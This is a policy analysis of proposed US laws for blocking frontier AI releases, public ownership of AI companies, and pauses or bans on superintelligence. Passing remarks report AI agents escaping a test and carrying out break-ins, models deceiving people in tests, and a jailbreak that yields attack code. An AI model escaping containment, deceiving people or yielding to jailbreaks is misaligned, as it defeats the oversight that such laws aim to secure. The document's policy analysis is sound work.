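| Effect on state law | No override | Overrides new duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Overrides laws on certain AI risks | Overrides some laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |
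| Status, early December 2026 | In House Homeland Security Committee | In House Energy and Commerce Committee; Trahan has put forward a revision | Split into several bills | Talks stalled in September | Not public |

The table shows how much the House proposals changed in seven weeks. The June draft relied on disclosure, audits and fines. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the FRONTIER Act mainly a visibility bill, but says it now comes "with a big stick attached", meaning the emergency order.

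### Where to draw the line

Lawmakers have to choose a threshold before they know which models will be dangerous. Training compute is easy to measure in advance, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. The FRONTIER Act would let a new Commerce official raise its compute threshold of 10²⁶ but not lower it, so a dangerous model trained with less compute would not be covered until Congress amended the law. An earlier Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used the same threshold and required a joint resolution to change it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Anthropic's framework, the basis of its draft bill, set the threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵, as Quartz (2026) reported.

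The AI Kill Switch Act measures compute in dollars, so its threshold rises as chips get cheaper and $100 million buys more operations. The Homeland Security Department would have to update the definitions every year and could broaden or narrow them. This is the best solution in these bills to thresholds that go out of date quickly, but it also gives the department some power to expand its own authority.

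Where the threshold is set also affects competition. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, argues that tying coverage to large research spending lets smaller companies build products without "unnecessary federal red tape". This is true of the most expensive duties, since only developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would need continuous assessment by a licensed outside body. A developer with little revenue would still have to publish reports and obey emergency orders if it trained a model above the compute threshold, though few start-ups can afford a training run of that size.

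### Harm that nobody foresaw

An official can block a model in advance only if someone has noticed the danger. The FRONTIER Act requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material", but the most damaging dangers may be ones that nobody thought to test for. The AI Kill Switch Act does not require foresight because it applies only after something has gone wrong, so it does not protect the first victims.

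The bill also leaves out the kind of incident that preceded it. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. That breach began in an internal test with an unreleased model, but the bill covers systems offered to customers and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out. The FRONTIER Act covers development and internal use, but its threshold is high. Baker Botts found that none of the incidents leading labs had disclosed involved deaths on a large scale or damage over $1 billion. Commerce would have had to show that one of these incidents made a much larger one imminent.

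Supporters can reply that a blocking power is only one part of these laws. Incident reports and evaluators inside companies should reveal some dangers before they grow, and FRONTIER would require a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. An unforeseen danger may still go undetected, but a company working alone would miss it too. The blocking power would shorten the time between discovering the danger and stopping it.

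### Who controls the officials

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, has objected that Amodei's plan gives officials an off switch without explaining what would keep them honest. According to Freedom Bunker, Le Pogam also expects large incumbents to write the rules and "close the club behind them". The first objection is about procedure, on which the bills differ greatly.

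The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination alone. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close to allow it. The company then has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary picks, must decide within 30 days of the request, and the Secretary has the burden of showing "adequate evidence". The order lapses within 45 days unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed.

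A court can review a final order, but until one is issued, it can review a provisional order only if the company brings a constitutional claim. If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse, a judge may never consider its merits. The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so the government could issue a similar order under this bill without judicial review of the evidence. The bill also does not fully guarantee the promised published tests, because the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment for a final order only if the department has published relevant methods.

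The bill also limits the government. Any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order under the act. An official who gave a different reason, such as foreign access to the model, might still argue that the limit did not apply.

The AI Kill Switch Act is quicker but harsher on the company, which has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration. The order stays in force meanwhile, and if the department does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can then go to the federal appeals court in Washington.

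Anthropic's draft reverses the sequence by requiring Commerce to persuade a judge before it could stop a model. No other agency could suspend one. This is the strongest protection against an arbitrary order. Waiting for a judge could be dangerous in an emergency, though American courts can issue temporary orders within a day or so when the evidence is clear.

### A developer that drafts its own rules

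These protections would help Anthropic itself, which had two models taken offline in June. Anthropic's June framework named four catastrophic risks, but the draft bill's grounds for a block, as Baker Botts describes them, cover only three. They omit AI that speeds up AI development, the risk behind Amodei's proposed wait. The draft may predate his change of emphasis, but it is fair to ask why the company's own bill leaves this risk out.

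One argument for still letting developers draft legislation is that they know things about their models that no one else does. Congress can compare a company's text with others before adopting any of it. Anthropic's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, for example, also appears in the FRONTIER Act. This match is only limited support for the threshold, because Anthropic borrowed language from California's laws and the House sponsors may have done the same. The comparison is most useful where a company's draft is more lenient toward developers than the other texts are. Anthropic's draft is more lenient about who must act first and which dangers count.

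### Fines and state law

The fines are modest compared with the companies' income. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $126 million a day in the second quarter of 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act's top penalty of $20 million a day would take 16% of that, and the FRONTIER Act's $10 million would take 8%. A company in a close race might pay and carry on. A court injunction and the FRONTIER Act's threat of prison for anyone who wilfully breaks an emergency order would probably deter executives more.

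Congress has been more divided over preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, than over the power to block a release. Preemption would give companies one set of rules but could leave the public with weaker protection. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The three-year version in the Great American AI Act also met resistance on the right. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

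Opinion has since moved towards a federal floor, which sets a minimum and lets states go further. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that works as a ceiling. On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act so that stricter state laws would survive. Amodei also wants any federal law to be "primarily" a floor, although his company's draft would override some state rules.

### A jailbreak that adds little danger

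The differences between the proposals matter most in a doubtful case. Suppose a company earned $2 billion last year from a model whose training cost well over $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations. A user publishes a jailbreak that makes the model write working attack code for known software flaws, but nobody has been hurt. Several weaker models, some open-weight, can already write the same code.

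The AI Kill Switch Act might permit a block, even though it requires an incident. Its definition of "loss of control" includes a system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, however little harm results. Homeland Security could argue that a jailbroken model does this. The company could answer that the model is following a user's instructions and has not escaped anyone's control, which seems the more natural reading. Even if the department won, its order would have to be proportionate, so closing the offending accounts would be easier to defend than a full shutdown. The bill does not compare a model with what weaker models can do.

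Under the FRONTIER Act, much depends on the meaning of "publicly available". The relevant clause covers help with a cyber weapon only if people cannot get that help publicly, and they can get it from the weaker models. But a separate exclusion for public information counts only sources "other than a foundation model", such as textbooks, which rules out other general-purpose AI models. Commerce could argue that the same rule should apply to both passages. It would still have to show an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion of damage to which this model would materially contribute, which would be hard if an attacker could quickly switch to a weaker model. A final order would probably fail in court, but a provisional order could keep the model offline for up to 45 days.

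The narrow exclusion sensibly prevents one careless release from protecting every later model with the same skill, as would happen if help from any other AI model counted as public. But it could also lead the government to remove a model when doing so would make almost nobody safer.

Of the other proposals, the Great American AI Act draft would not let a public authority block a release. Anthropic's draft probably would not either, because Commerce would need to convince a judge of a catastrophic near-term risk, and the model would normally stay available while the judge considered the case. The Senate draft might, but the negotiators had not settled what counts as "unsafe" or as "reasonable" precautions.

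### Prospects in Congress

None of these proposals is law. The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Eleven bills carrying most of the rest of the Great American AI Act draft cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached the House Floor*). The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties in November (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*). By early December Obernolte had not formally joined Trahan's revised version, though he and Trahan were still talking.

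Newer proposals are stronger. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one House Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. It would let the Commerce Secretary block a release and let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current bills but object that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Its emergency powers to halt a model, however, would apply almost at once.

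Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the session ends. Bills that have not passed will expire in early January and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI. If he vetoed the bill, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate with every member voting, so a united Democratic party would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

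## The view that the public should own or share frontier AI

Some people argue that the public should own frontier AI, or part of it, because even if regulators could block releases, a company would still control almost everything else. It would choose what to train next, which customers get scarce computing time and what a model refuses to do, and its shareholders would keep the profits. Whoever holds the weights and the compute makes these choices every day, while a regulator hears only about the ones the law requires a company to report.

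Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, is the best-known advocate of this view. In June 2026 he proposed that the public take half the stock of the largest American AI companies. People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank, identifies three reasons in his argument: AI companies trained their models on other people's work and should pay for it, voting shares would let the government steer the companies, and the public would receive some of the gains. Only steering the companies requires ownership, since Congress could collect the payment and spread the gains through a tax.

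*No One Can Control the Future* (2026), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, disputes the claim about other people's work, arguing that all new technology borrows from the old and that "influence does not create ownership". This is a good answer to a demand for a veto over a company's decisions, but a weaker one to a demand for payment, since copyright law already requires payment for some uses of other people's work.

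### Four forms of ownership

Under full nationalisation, the state takes over the companies and runs them. The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for this in October, and his *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. In a public-private project, governments and companies build frontier models together and share the cost. Under a public alternative, a government or university builds its own models or computers and leaves the companies alone, much as the BBC broadcasts alongside commercial channels. A government or charity can also hold a stake in a company that private managers still run. Its shares may carry votes or only a right to dividends.

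Some writers use "nationalisation" more loosely. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that it has already begun, through subsidies, government contracts and export controls as well as equity stakes. These measures give governments influence, but a company under an export control still owns its weights and keeps its profits, so the word is more useful if it refers to ownership.

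### A partnership of allied governments

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out a public-private project in detail. The United States would lead it, with allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and with companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Google and OpenAI. The closest model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin builds aircraft for the United States and for allies who paid different amounts for different levels of access. The plan has five phases:

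1. The governments agree on money, partners and a site. They commit to buying the next generation of AI chips, because companies will already have ordered the current one.
2. The partnership builds a computing cluster and trains one frontier model as a pilot, with safety tests before, during and after training.
3. If the pilot succeeds, the partnership repeats it on a larger scale with each new generation of chips, roughly every one to two years.
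4. It absorbs the remaining private and national frontier projects.
5. It makes agreements with rivals such as China. They would not join, but they could receive evidence about its training runs, as countries do under arms-control treaties.

In the fourth phase, chip makers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership, which would pass them on to licensed companies after using them. The phase would not ban private developers, who could join the partnership, train smaller models or adapt the partnership's models. But exclusive sales would have much the same effect as a ban for a company that wanted to stay at the frontier independently.

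Belfield ranks this plan against leaving frontier AI to private companies or to a single government, with 1 as the best score.

| Quality | Private companies | One government | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owner to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
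| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These are one researcher's judgments. The security ranking is the best supported. The research organisation RAND defines five levels of protection for model weights, and in 2024 no company had reached the third, which should stop criminal gangs. Only the fourth and fifth are meant to stop determined states. A government can require those levels, though staff would find them unpleasant to work under. They might need security vetting that covers their finances and sex lives, and might have to work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones.

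The ranking on legitimacy is less convincing. It is based on several democratic governments taking part, but Belfield expects the United States to make the decisions and consult the others. The allies could complain or leave. A citizen of Japan or the Netherlands would have a little more influence over the partnership than over OpenAI, and a citizen of India or Brazil would have none.

Belfield admits that the plan concentrates power, taking frontier development "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one", but argues that high costs have already concentrated it and that Congress and the courts could supervise a single project. With four developers, though, a customer, employee or government treated badly by one can turn to another. The partnership would remove that option, so the supervision would have to work well from the start.

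The plan has also become harder to carry out since 2024. Belfield thought companies might struggle to pay for the largest training runs on their own, which would have given them a reason to join. They have since raised the money, and five of them own most of the world's AI compute.

### The nuclear comparison

Supporters of public ownership often point to nuclear energy, where the United States began with a public monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the civilian Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissile material and of nearly all the plants that made it. Companies and universities ran many of the sites as contractors. In 1954 Congress let companies build and own reactors under licence, but the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964.

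The history of atomic energy shows that a democracy can keep a dangerous technology in public hands and later let companies in gradually. But in 1946 the government had paid for the bomb and already owned the factories, so the Atomic Energy Act took very little away from anyone. Private companies built frontier AI, so Congress would have to buy them, take their property and fight over compensation, or persuade them to join. AI also has far more users than fissile material did in 1946, when the military was essentially the only customer. More than a billion people now use AI, and many of them would notice if a public owner ran it badly.

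Chips are a better comparison to uranium than weights are, because anyone who has a copy of the weights can make another, which is why Belfield's plan depends on chips. Each of the goods covered by nuclear export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies. A government could therefore control new chips more easily than nuclear equipment, but it would have less control over the millions of chips that companies already own.

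The nuclear monopoly is a poor example of public control. Belfield notes that officials hid the wartime project's funding from Congress, the Cabinet and the vice-president. The United States shut out Britain and Canada after they had contributed research and scientists. The Atomic Energy Commission later had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. Critics said it was too lenient, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the safety work to a separate regulator. A public owner of frontier AI would face the same conflict if it also decided whether its models were safe to release.

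### What public bodies have built

The European Union has one of the largest public plans. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told EU leaders in November that it wants seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). That is about the cost of a single one-gigawatt data centre in America. The Commission's original 2025 plan gave each site about 100,000 advanced chips. Seven such sites would have 700,000 chips, which might equal 1.5 to 2 million H100s, since the newest chips each do the work of two or more. OpenAI was already using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s in December 2025. The EU's planned compute would be enough to train a strong model if one developer had all of it, but the plan is to spread it over many companies and researchers.

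American public computing for AI research is smaller. In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics access to computers and data. Anthropic now spends that much on compute and infrastructure in less than four weeks. The National Science Foundation began a pilot in 2024, partly with computing time and credits that Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies donated. The Energy Department has a bigger project, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory, but is relying on Nvidia and Oracle to build it.

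Switzerland has gone furthest with a public model. In September 2025, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus with its weights, training code and training data. *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026), published on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, calls Apertus proof that practical AI does not need AI companies' enormous budgets. This is fair for many uses, such as translation or answering questions about public services.

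But Apertus is not a frontier model. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations used in training is six times the product of those two numbers, or about 6 × 10²⁴. That is a third of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, a 2023 model, and a sixteenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The Swiss can inspect and keep Apertus, but it gives them no say over what OpenAI releases.

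A public body can also start from an open-weight model that someone else trained, which is much cheaper than training its own. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government holding a copy of such a model can use it on its own terms, because no supplier can withdraw it. But Grogan's claim that open models had caught up with the frontier no longer holds. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best of them about three months behind. A government that relies on open models also depends on foreign companies, mostly Chinese, to keep publishing new ones.

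### Shares for the public

Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would impose a one-time tax of half a company's stock, payable in shares. It would cover companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales. A company such as Google would have to split off its AI business so that only that part was taxed. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, says that a seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

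The fund would aim to pay out 5% of its value a year. On $7 trillion that is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American, as Sanders promises. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Private investors would own the other half of each company and would presumably get the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. That is about eight times the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI businesses of larger companies would contribute too, but Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit. The payments might come eventually, but they could not start soon at anything like that level.

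The proposed stake is also unusually large. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cites as a model, holds no more than 10% of any public company, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. Owning half of a company comes close to controlling it, unlike investing in small holdings across thousands of companies.

OpenAI has discussed a milder version of public ownership, according to a Financial Times report cited by Ziady (2026) in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*. Under the proposal, the company would give the government 5% of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. Other AI companies would do the same, and a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil money, would hold the shares. Congress might have to approve the plan. President Trump liked the general idea and later told TIME "I might" when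 asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic had held no such talks as of July.

Such stakes worry people because a government that owns part of a company stands to lose money when it restricts the company's models. When OpenAI offered the government shares, the White House had just asked it to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few approved partners. OpenAI was therefore offering shares to the same government that was deciding how widely it could sell its product. The timing does not prove that the two sides made a bargain, and Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman had been pitching the idea to officials well before Sanders made his own proposal public.

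Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar objection in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, comparing the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. He also says the administration acquired these stakes without approval from Congress. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) raises the same concern from the left, and prefers publicly built AI because a public stake in companies ties the public interest to their profits.

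The government's existing stakes in companies show that financial gain and control can be separated. In 2025 it put $8.9 billion into the chip maker Intel for about a tenth of its shares. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* valued the holding at roughly $41 billion in October 2026, after a peak of $61 billion. The public has a large gain on paper, but the government has no seat on Intel's board. At U.S. Steel, the government can veto some decisions through a single "golden share". A stake like the one in Intel would give the public part of an AI company's gains but leave its managers in control. A golden share could give the public a veto over releases without taking half of any company's stock, but that would leave open who uses the veto and by what rules.

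### What OpenAI's charity restrained

OpenAI has tested charitable ownership for a decade. Its founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015 to make advanced AI benefit humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise money. The non-profit's board controlled this arm, and early investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in.

The charity had full legal control of OpenAI, and its board used that power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive and said he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its compute, had offered to hire them, so OpenAI could have lost both its staff and its compute. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

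In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the charity's control. It dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based. State attorneys general supervise charities and can sue to stop them from giving away their assets. In October 2025 both officials accepted a different arrangement. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The arrangement also removed the limit on investors' returns. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, and Microsoft about 27%.

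The attorneys general attached several conditions. The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them. On safety questions, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. The company must notify the attorneys general of major changes to its governance.

Formally, that committee has the power that many bills in Congress would give a public official. Its independence is limited, because the foundation and the company started with almost the same directors. The conditions required only two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to arrange this. The strongest evidence that the committee matters would be its stopping a model against the wishes of OpenAI's management.

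Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor, sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to halt the restructuring while the case went on, and in January 2026 she ruled that a jury should hear his claims. His case rested on what OpenAI had promised him as a donor, whereas the attorneys general act for the public and can enforce the 2025 conditions without proving a broken promise.

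Charitable ownership restrained OpenAI mostly in how it could reorganise itself. State officials kept the charity in formal control because the law protects charitable assets. They would have had no such grounds to intervene in a company that had been private from the start. There is much less evidence that the charity slowed the company down in its daily decisions about what to build and when to sell it.

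### Cost, competition and state power

The most obvious objection to full nationalisation is the price. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in March 2026, and CoinGape reports that it has since sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Belfield thinks this makes nationalisation very unlikely, and expects fierce opposition in court to seizing the companies without paying. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* suggests waiting until the companies fail and then turning them into national laboratories. That would be much cheaper, but both companies' revenue has grown very quickly in 2026, so they may not fail.

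A state that bought an AI company might also lose what made it valuable. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard points to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that staff have but nobody has written down. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in 2023, which showed how easily a company could lose that skill. Government pay and security rules would give staff more reasons to go. Public projects are also often delayed, and the F-35 programme that Belfield takes as a model is notorious for running late and over budget. People who think AI is advancing too fast may not mind a slower developer, but the delay helps only if competitors slow down too.

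Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that competition reveals which ideas work, whereas under public ownership officials would choose the winners and companies would focus on pleasing politicians. He also cites OECD findings of politically motivated interference in state-owned firms. This is a strong objection to a single national or allied project, but it hardly applies to a public alternative like Apertus, which adds a competitor without taking anything away from the others. Thierer prefers broad taxes and general regulation, and a tax does look like a simpler way to share the gains than a public stake.

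The most serious objection is that the state may abuse what it owns. Early in 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use emergency production powers to make Anthropic change its terms of use. Anthropic could resist partly because it was a separate company, and a nationalised laboratory could not have done so. Belfield's own table ranks a project run by a single government worst on misuse, below private companies.

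Supporters on the left take the point seriously. Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) argues that public ownership alone does not make AI democratic, because elites can control a state enterprise too. It calls for a role for workers whose jobs are at risk. Sanders tries to provide a safeguard by having Congress draw up the list of candidates for his commission. But the president would still make every nomination, and if the president's party held the Senate, it might be able to confirm all seven members without votes from the other party.

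## The view that the most advanced development should be slowed or banned

Public ownership would change who builds frontier AI, but it would not make a model easier to control. Nobody can yet show that a system far more capable than people would keep obeying them, and a mistake might be impossible to undo. Some critics therefore argue that neither companies nor states should build such a system until someone can show this.

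The incidents of 2026 give the first claim some support. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had escaped from a test in July, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Some incidents involved ordinary errors that a careful developer can fix, such as a badly configured network. The incidents show that control is poor today, but not that it is impossible. The weaker claim is enough for the argument, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build.

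One objection to a halt is that nobody can prove the safety of a machine that doesn't exist, and that researchers learn to control models by building and studying them. A halt could then block the work that would justify ending it. This matters more for a long halt than a short one, since researchers still have plenty to learn from existing models.

### Slowing, pausing and banning

Slowing development means continuing at a lower speed, for instance with a required wait between models. Amodei supports that but opposes a general pause. A pause stops certain work completely until a set date or event. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said in January that he would support one if he knew that other countries and companies would pause too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Sanders is the best-known supporter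 in Congress of a permanent ban.

In 2025 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with others, called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at most mental tasks. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes their conditions for lifting it, "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". Because the prohibition could be lifted, the proposal is closer to a pause with a very demanding condition than to a permanent ban.

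The best-known call for a pause was an open letter of March 2023. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists, including Bengio and Elon Musk, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. No leading lab stopped, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

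### "Pacing the Frontier"

The 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked for much less. Published on 28 July, it is a single sentence asking the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if that became necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all at companies building frontier models. The total later passed 1,290, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. The signatories include Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

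Someone who expects never to need a slowdown could still sign a letter like this, so the numbers show support for being able to slow development rather than for slowing it. They are still striking, because most of the signatories would probably lose money if their employers slowed down.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem the tools are meant to solve as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. The labs are in this position because they compete for customers, so a promise to slow down changes little unless each lab can check that the others are keeping it.

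OpenAI endorsed the idea, saying AI might at some point advance so fast that the world would need to pace it. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, argues that companies and governments have to prepare before they need to coordinate, because by then it will be too late to learn how. That is a good reason to build the tools for pacing AI, but it doesn't settle who would decide to use them or on what evidence.

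### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced this bill on 23 September 2026. It combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on less powerful systems.

Stan reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) that the bill defines a system as superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

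The pause covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's and about half of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, so the pause would stop work on many models far from superintelligence. It would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

The bill sets no date for the end of the pause, and much would depend on the president, who would nominate the department's head. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it sooner by quickly appointing people who would write lenient rules. Trump told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

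After the pause, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit a plan before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains. Regulators would have full access to its systems, staff and facilities, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). They could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

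The bill separately bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Casar has promised that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT". That promise may be hard to reconcile with a ban on the capacity to deceive, because models already on sale sometimes deceive people in tests. Crowell & Moring reads the definition of superintelligence itself as including abilities such as breaking into secured systems. On that reading, the permanent ban could reach some of today's models.

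The bill would set prison terms of up to 20 years. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that these would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals outside companies, who violate the law recklessly. Prosecutors would have to prove only that an executive ignored a serious risk of building superintelligence, not that the executive meant to build it. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as legal action forcing it to dissolve. Sanders says he modelled the penalties on those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

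His office also says the bill would hold companies to their own promises. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would "halt further development" if it could not operate its technology safely, and Anthropic and Meta made similar commitments. The office claims that none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep its promise. This is a little unfair to OpenAI, which paused training after the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI alone decided when that pause would end.

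A few employees of the leading companies endorse the bill. They include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill was still in committee in November. The new Democratic majorities may give it a hearing, but Trump would almost certainly veto the bill.

### The San Francisco lawsuit

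On 12 November 2026, four non-profits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court rather than wait for Congress to act. They want an immediate injunction barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). The order would also stop work on AI built to improve itself continuously without human oversight (Legal Reader, *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*). The Alliance's support for a freeze is surprising because in September it declined to endorse the Sanders ban and called for "a more measured approach".

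The suit relies on section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Plaintiffs can use it to challenge conduct that breaks another law. In this case, they allege that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the health or comfort of a whole community, and violating state policies on safe AI development and computer security. They also cite a California law that bars developers from using the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That rules out an obvious defence for the July break-ins, but the plaintiffs must still prove the rest of their case.

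Much of their evidence comes from the companies' leaders. Amodei has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, and Musk has said that AI could destroy civilisation. The complaint also cites an Anthropic securities filing from two days earlier, in which the company said that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

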